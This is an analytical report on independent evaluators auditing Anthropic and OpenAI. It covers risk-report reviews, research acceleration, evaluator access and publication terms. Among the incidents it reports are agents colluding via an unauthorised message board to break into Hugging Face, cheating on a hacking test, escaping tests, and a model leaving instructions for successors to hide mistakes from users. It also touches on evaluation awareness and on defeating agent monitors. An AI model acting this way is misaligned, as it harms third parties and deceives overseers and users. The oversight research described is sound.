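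| March 2026 | The same, for Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | The full report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages | Anthropic prepared a revised report |
| May 2026 | The risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | Agreed, but only because of evidence from outside the report | Survey questions, an internal review, some results of internal monitoring | None for METR to judge, though the report relied on unpublished evidence | METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of a staff survey |
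| November 2026 | AI makes research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast | The public report understates the acceleration | The public and private reports and other internal data | Limited the detail METR could give about its estimates | Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis |

METR published the remaining review on 20 October 2026. It covered the August report's section on misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

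### Agreement in 2025

Anthropic's 2025 report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions an AI system takes on its own that later help cause a catastrophe. The company considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

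A small team at METR read successive drafts between 20 August and 26 October 2025. The team compared the full text with the redacted one and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut in the public version. The cuts included details of how the company trains its models and filters their data, which would plausibly have helped competitors. METR also told readers which cuts mattered to its verdict, so they knew where they were relying on METR's word. These were the estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from it.

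The review corrected at least one error. Opus 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic reads this text for signs of bad intentions. If a model is penalized in training for what it writes there, it may learn to leave the bad intentions out. METR asked how much of this pressure there had been, and Anthropic said it was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that this might not be true, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. The people who gave it had better access than METR but hadn't looked closely enough until METR asked for details.

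METR had less success in testing whether Anthropic's answers were honest. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers, so that it could compare the two accounts. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and also let METR contact other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. METR also could not directly verify the estimates of computing power. A review like this can catch honest mistakes, but probably not deliberate deception by the developer.

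Anthropic's own reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, also endorsed the conclusion while criticising parts of the argument. Their names appear on *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), and Anthropic (2025) released their review alongside METR's. The agreement is reassuring, but the two opinions were not independent, because METR had read a draft of the internal review near the start of its work. Both groups also worked mainly from evidence Anthropic had collected.

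### Weaker arguments in 2026

In March 2026, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, this time for Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The reviewers also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

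METR reviewed both the original report of 11 February and a revised draft of 3 March, and asked readers to refer to its review of the original. This is a useful rule, because a company that revised its report after private criticism and showed only the reviewer's final verdict would appear to have done better work than it had.

The May review covered a different danger, that AI systems able to do research without people might advance dangerous technologies too quickly for anyone to control. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because the model had scored too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for those tests to rule this out.

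METR found several faults in the survey:

- The most reassuring answer available was that the model had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace such a researcher within three months. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have chosen the same answer.
- The survey's opening told employees that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".
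- Five people at first gave an answer that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant, but not the employees whose answers implied less risk. Any misunderstandings that made the model look safer therefore stayed in the results.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations. Anthropic itself told METR about the missing answer. The case fits the argument for combining insiders and outsiders, because the company's staff knew about the missing answer and METR saw why it mattered.

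METR also objected that AI might greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it. People might still choose the direction while AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results. Anthropic's argument ruled out only full automation. METR's objection looked stronger six months later, when it found that research at Anthropic had sped up a great deal with people still in charge.

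METR (2026) nevertheless accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but customers had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a scientific field, and METR's own tests also suggested that it couldn't.

In March, too, METR would have been less confident without several weeks of uneventful public use. Such evidence is good, but it doesn't exist when a company is deciding whether to release a model. A reviewer judging the same documents just before release might therefore have reached a less favourable verdict. METR does test some models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but testing a model is different from judging the company's whole argument that it is safe.

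Reviewers who examine a company's argument tend to cover only the subjects the company chose. The August 2026 report covered autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. It left hacking out of the main dangers, although the best-known incidents involving AI agents that summer were break-ins. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) calls the omission odd. METR also had its own limits. It did not review the February report's sections on weapons, and said it lacked the expertise in those fields and in cybersecurity to judge whether AI research would be automated first.

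Anthropic's reports sometimes err on the side of caution. In August the company raised its rating for misalignment risk, although it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

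Anthropic let its model Claude Mythos 5 read internal messages, documents and code for the model's own review of the August report. That was broader access than METR described in its earlier reviews. Anthropic evidently found it easier to show this material to its own AI system than to outsiders. When thezvi wrote about the report, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review.

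### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR's most ambitious project at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR set out to answer its own questions instead of reviewing an argument the company had written. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. METR called the result *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

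thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of what it saw:

- test scores for models that Anthropic had not released
- historical data on the efficiency of training and the computing power used for it
- staff numbers, and which employees had contributed to which advances
- surveys of how much faster employees thought AI made them
- the amount of code written and the money spent on running AI agents
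- internal documents about research that AI systems had done on their own

METR also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic employees, within an agreed scope that excluded the most sensitive subjects. Two Anthropic specialists in measuring this kind of acceleration met with METR often and did some of the analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it judged too sensitive to provide.

The best public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic uses its own version of an index developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before then:

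acceleration = growth rate since October 2025 ÷ growth rate before October 2025

Anthropic made progress an estimated 1.9 times as fast as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's overall judgement was similar but less certain. It thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The wider range is sensible because the index may be a poor measure of ability. It favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger. The index may also have understated how much the models' practical effects were growing.

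METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) puts METR's estimate at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. Other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. AI systems were mostly helping researchers rather than replacing them.

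Employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, those who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and faster individuals do not make a company faster by the same amount. For example, if AI made half of a project's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole project would go only 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.85, times as fast.

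Anthropic's and METR's estimates were closer than the headlines suggested. In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). It later estimated at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9, because it included newer, unreleased models. METR's estimate doesn't refute the August statement by itself, because its range includes values well below two and the index compares two periods, while the August statement compared research with and without AI. METR's finding that the public report understated the acceleration also drew on the private version and other internal data.

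Access to Anthropic's unreleased models made it hard to argue that the company's progress had jumped once, with the Mythos model, and had otherwise continued at the old rate. With only the released models, thezvi notes, someone could still have argued this. METR also found no major obstacle likely to slow progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible obstacles shifted several times as it received more detailed information, and a shorter visit could have led to a different conclusion.

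### What the redactions leave readers to trust

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the removed material.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development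 Amid Slowdown Calls*, and so is one of the two people who approve its risk reports.

The argument about a roadmap is plausible. If a particular training method had produced much of the gain, publishing it could speed up every competitor within months. But the same cuts protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to publish and how much was only commercially valuable. METR's public statement describes Anthropic's reason for the cuts but doesn't settle this question.

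METR acknowledged in its statement on the redactions that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, 2026). Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore have to trust that Anthropic's data were accurate, that the few things it withheld from METR didn't matter, and that METR interpreted the rest sensibly. METR's own team disagreed on some points, and outsiders can't see which side had the better arguments.

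METR's judgement deserves some weight for several reasons. Its staff had not expected a large acceleration, so they were not simply confirming an earlier belief. The result was also awkward for Anthropic, because its chief executive had called in September, during the assessment, for the industry to slow down. And if Anthropic releases the newer models, anyone will be able to check part of the judgement by testing whether the models fit the faster trend.

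They won't be able to check the causes in the same way. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic attributed a jump in its models' abilities to human research, not AI assistance. In a passage quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, the company called its interviews with the people involved its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". It gave outside reviewers more detail. METR later found that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, which is compatible with Anthropic's claim, but the public evidence can't confirm that claim for the spring 2026 jump.

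Readers had to take much less on trust in the earlier reviews. In 2025 the public could follow most of Anthropic's argument, and METR vouched for a few short gaps. In November 2026 the public received METR's conclusion, one good set of test scores, and a description of evidence that the public could not see. This is still worth having, because before METR's visit Anthropic was the only source on how fast its internal research was going.

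One alternative is to show the full report to someone with public authority. thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the information. Legislators could then question METR and Anthropic about the evidence without publishing it, but they would need expert staff to make much use of it.

Outsiders with access can become targets for hackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed the parts of its systems reachable from the internet. It believed they had obtained nothing sensitive either time.

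### A pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company. After the companies decided which private facts it could disclose, METR wrote the public report. Because the pilot covered companies rather than individual releases, it could include models that no customer had seen.

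METR organised its findings by means, motive and opportunity. It judged that AI agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the pilot without METR telling anyone. This could seriously bias the results. If six companies had joined and two had left after METR found severe problems at both, readers would see a report on four companies without severe problems and have no reason to suspect that anything was missing. There is no evidence that this happened, but under the pilot's terms METR would not have disclosed it.

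METR was unusually frank about the other compromises. It mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to them, partly to stay on good terms with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and had little bearing on its main conclusions. Any careful auditor leaves out claims that are both weak and irrelevant. But a reader commenting on METR's summary worried that, when evaluators are invited in, "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

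METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, although bank supervisors routinely compare banks. It could probably have compared them, since it had collected similar information from all four in the same month, but the companies might not have joined if they had expected a public ranking. Customers and legislators who read the report learn about the industry as a whole but little about which developer needs the most attention.

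These compromises make the report's warning more credible, because METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start running without permission even though the rules favoured the companies at nearly every point. The same compromises would make a reassuring result much harder to trust.

METR has also tested controls directly. In October 2026 it announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found a number of new vulnerabilities, as METR's evaluator had at Anthropic in March. Staff at both companies had missed some weaknesses in their own systems, but two visits are too few to show how common such weaknesses are.

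### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This was the most prominent of several incidents that year. The Next Web reported that another agent had used fake identities to plant malicious software, that OpenAI had disclosed that two more models escaped their tests, and that Anthropic had also had incidents.

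OpenAI let three investigators examine what its agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026).

The investigators confirmed that agents had carried out the break-in together. From 7 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, described agents cheating on a test of hacking ability and cooperating for days to get the cheating accepted. These findings mattered because a single faulty agent and a large cooperating group need different remedies. Cotra, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face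 attack surprised me*, called the incident a major warning.

The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This gives readers more reason to trust the published findings. But OpenAI had already influenced the result when it defined which dates belonged to the incident. Greenblatt gives that period as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research (2026), which published the same report, lists 26 June to 13 July as the dates in scope. The investigators' statement covers only what OpenAI removed, not what they might have found outside the agreed dates or questions.

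In July, METR had described a fuller inquiry that would establish what the agents did and why, trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and judge whether the company's planned remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. The six-day visit was the narrower kind, and it produced good evidence of how the agents behaved but much weaker evidence on whether OpenAI had fixed the cause.

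A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI, but not the investigators, for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, and a law requiring that access after serious incidents. Crash investigators have had decades to develop their methods, while nobody yet knows how to find the cause of an AI agent's behaviour as reliably as engineers find the cause of a broken part. Even so, the investigators could have tried if they had been given more time and wider access.

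The inquiry did allow US senators to question someone whose organisation had seen evidence inside OpenAI but did not work for the company. On 30 September Chris Painter, METR's president, submitted written testimony to the Senate about the incident and similar risks across the industry.

### Did the outsiders change any decisions?

The reviews most clearly affected what Anthropic wrote. METR records that in 2025 it asked about the pressure on the models' reasoning, and that Anthropic then investigated further and revised its report. METR's question almost certainly caused the revision. The expected correction to the May 2026 survey result would be another example. Such changes make the reports more accurate, but METR didn't think either fault altered the final conclusion about risk.

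METR's advice may have had less effect on how Anthropic tests its models. In October 2025 METR warned that the company was underestimating evaluation awareness and suggested ways to test for it. The same problem was METR's main disagreement with the next sabotage report, in March 2026. Anthropic may have ignored the advice, or it may have tried to follow it and found the problem difficult, since nobody has a reliable way to prevent a capable model from recognising that it might be in a test.

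A published record of recommendations and responses would help to distinguish these cases. METR produced one in October 2025 for gpt-oss, a set of models that OpenAI had released for anyone to download. It set out what METR and others had recommended for OpenAI's safety experiments and how the company had followed up. If every review produced a list like this, outsiders could see how much advice a developer accepted and which kinds it tended to refuse.

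Larger decisions are harder to attribute to outside review. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model about a month after the Hugging Face report, but said its own tests were the reason. The report may have made managers more cautious, or the model might have failed those tests anyway.

Anthropic's decisions in November came even closer to METR's findings. Its safety framework has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. On 5 November METR published its assessment, and Cotra said the threshold already appeared to have been crossed. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models.

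The order of events suggests that METR may well have made it harder for Anthropic to delay. But Anthropic may have been about to reach the same decision by itself. McCandlish had already said on 5 November that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy. Anthropic had also held the underlying data all along, and had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 before METR's report appeared. The incidents involving AI agents, the approaching share sale and the chief executive's public call for a slowdown could also have influenced the timing.

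## The agreements under which outsiders now examine AI developers

In June 2026, OpenAI could still stop METR from publishing its results. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol that month under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Such a team has an obvious reason to soften an alarming finding, and readers couldn't see what it had asked METR to change. Seven months earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments as a way to validate safety claims and protect against blind spots.

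By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both signed agreements that gave some outsiders more freedom. The companies negotiated the terms themselves, and those terms differ a good deal.

### From a pledge to signed agreements

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He also pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic and publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Within days OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

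Other executives were more cautious. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said the responsibility lies with each company, which should not release a product unless it is confident the product is safe.

On 18 September Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. On the same day more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter with minimum conditions for such work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wanted evaluators that are not owned or governed by any frontier AI company, do no other significant business with one, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also asked for broad access, independent control of findings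 and protection from retaliation. By October the letter had more than 200 signatures.

In late September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. UA.News lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the companies that agreed to it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its signatories did not settle who should carry out the evaluations, what the evaluators should see or what they could publish. A company could invite a friendly assessor for a week and reasonably argue that it had complied.

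Anthropic published its terms on 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI linked its agreements to the accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The accord was much easier to satisfy than the promise. OpenAI was also under legal pressure by then, because California had sued it over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

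### Anthropic's three tiers

Six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic, company laptops and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The METR employees may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or, in most cases, the architecture of the models.

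Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from outside evaluators because they may also work for its competitors, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. It generally tries to share these details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. This is a reasonable compromise, but Anthropic decides when the stakes are high enough. Architecture can matter for risk, since some designs might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

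METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

These terms are for the highest of three tiers, which NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes:

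1. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, and they can challenge the redactions publicly.
3. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

METR was the only organisation in the third tier in October. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biosecurity, was in the first tier. It was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. The company has promised to consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

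Caution makes particular sense for biological weapons, where a careless sentence could help someone build one, but a right to remove dangerous details would deal with that risk. A right to approve the whole report also lets the company block a harmless sentence such as "we think the safeguards are inadequate". There is no sign that Anthropic has used its approval right this way, though readers of a first-tier report would find it hard to tell if it had.

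The October terms didn't cover METR's assessment of how fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which began earlier in the year but was published three weeks after the terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, and Anthropic used that right heavily. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, described the project as separate from the embedded evaluators in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. The October terms allow redactions in narrower categories, which should leave more in METR's next reports. How much more depends on how the two organisations interpret those categories, since details of training and computing power are both commercially valuable and central to any judgement about speed.

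### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a defined subject. They can see some of the same models, source code, training data and monitoring systems as OpenAI's researchers, but each assessor has only the access required for its subject.

Apollo Research will have six people working with OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
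- Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The last claim supports the third, because a clean record of internal use is reassuring only if OpenAI would have noticed an attempt. This is a current concern because, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*, OpenAI had found GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, leaving instructions for later versions to hide mistakes from users. OpenAI can limit Apollo's access for security or technical reasons, or to protect intellectual property. Apollo gave no start date when it announced the project.

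METR plans two assessments of OpenAI. In the first, it will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. METR can sample versions of the model from different stages of training, read records of what it did and choose its own priorities within that run. In the second, METR will test OpenAI's systems for monitoring its agents, but the two organisations had agreed on this only in outline. Although the first assessment covers only one training run, METR's freedom within it is valuable because an assessor who picks the samples is much harder to mislead than one who reads what the company has picked.

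Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after its main training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training and help to find and fix problems. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. It is certainly closer to the second line of the three lines model than to an outside audit. It may help OpenAI improve safety more than a critical report would, but it gives everyone else less assurance.

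The agreements with METR at Anthropic and with Apollo at OpenAI are the easiest to compare, because each covers six people.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff | Selected models, code, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | With pre-approved staff; OpenAI must hear of others first |
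| Topics | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Payment | METR uses its own funds | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power for the tests |
| Approval before publication | None | OpenAI must attest to what staff say, unless Apollo can prove it |
| Permitted redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
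| Right to contest redactions | METR can question them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

### Information from staff conversations

Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it in discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can verify it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo can find the gap in the system's logs, it can publish the fact. Otherwise, it must ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions.

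There is a good reason for a rule like this, since the engineer might be wrong or repeating a rumour, and a published accusation is hard to withdraw. Careful auditors look for a second source anyway. But OpenAI's rule gives the company a say in which of its employees' statements count. The company also learns from a request for an attestation what somebody has been saying, and in a small team managers could probably guess who said it.

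The rule also makes it harder to catch a false answer by comparing a company's written replies with what its staff say, as METR tried to do at Anthropic in 2025. If an OpenAI employee contradicted the company, Apollo would have to prove the contradiction from records or get the company to attest to it.

Those records may be hard to get. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors can read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. Von Arx also thought only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI must approve the employees Apollo talks to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carried the NPR story.

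OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. It also pointed out that embedded evaluation has no established standards, and said it expected to deepen these relationships. That may happen, since Anthropic and METR reached their present terms after several more limited projects. Still, access to pre-approved colleagues but not to Slack isn't "employee-like" in any ordinary sense. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because he thought nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment.

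### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's relations with outside evaluators had already become an issue in October. On the 9th, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

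The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They also worried that OpenAI was backing away from its promise of embedded evaluators. Korbak later called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

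The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still tell it something that company policy forbids, and a company can't let every employee decide alone which secrets to share. But a company can also apply a vague confidentiality rule most strictly to the people who have embarrassed it. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate without seeing the messages and the policy.

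Whoever is right, some of the damage to auditing may be the same, because other employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs and that one of them blames a conversation with METR. As an invented example, suppose five engineers know about a serious fault, and each has an independent 30% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. There is then an 83% chance that the assessor hears about it. If fear reduces each engineer's chance to 10%, that falls to 41%. If, in addition, only two of the five are on the pre-approved list and the others keep quiet, it falls to 19%. Nearly all the outside inquiries into secret government programmes needed a tip from someone inside, so the effect could be large.

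A written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both honest employees, who could check it before speaking, and the company, which could cite it after a real breach. On 14 October, five days after OpenAI's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues also helps, because it makes sharing information normal.

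### The negotiations over publication

Amodei promised publication "without editorial control", but his company, Anthropic, sought strict control over evaluators' publications in negotiations. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story based partly on two unnamed people, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking that control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, so they discussed having their own employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

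Both companies objected to parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that the evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The terms both companies later announced are consistent with these replies, though press attention may have helped bring about those terms. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

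An evaluator can also soften a report even when no clause requires it. After their inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by the findings but acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

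The same inquiry shows that persistence can improve access. OpenAI and the investigators first planned a single two-day visit but ended up with three visits totalling six days. The investigators noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have written their report from the incomplete set. They later praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

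### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, although it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic described embedded specialists in September as having access "comparable to an employee's". In October, however, it described all its partnerships except METR's as early and more limited.

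Accenture also does a great deal of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group, training for about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models, and products they would develop and sell together. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Anthropic's coding tool, in what Amodei called its largest deployment yet. Accenture therefore earns money when customers trust Claude, and a harsh report could hurt its sales. By any plain reading, Accenture fails the open letter's condition on other significant business.

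Accenture's size may offset some of this. It works for many companies, so it can survive losing one, and it plans to evaluate other AI developers too. It also has a reputation to protect, as Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, seemed to recognise when he told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. When US law still allowed listed companies to hire their external auditor for internal audit as well, those that did had a lower risk of misleading accounts. Business ties therefore don't always produce worse work, though companies already at lower risk may have been more likely to choose this arrangement.

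METR is funded mostly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and says it can't accept gifts made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's funding rules only partly answer this criticism, because friendships and shared beliefs can also influence an evaluator. Its unwelcome finding about the speed of Anthropic's research is some evidence of its independence.

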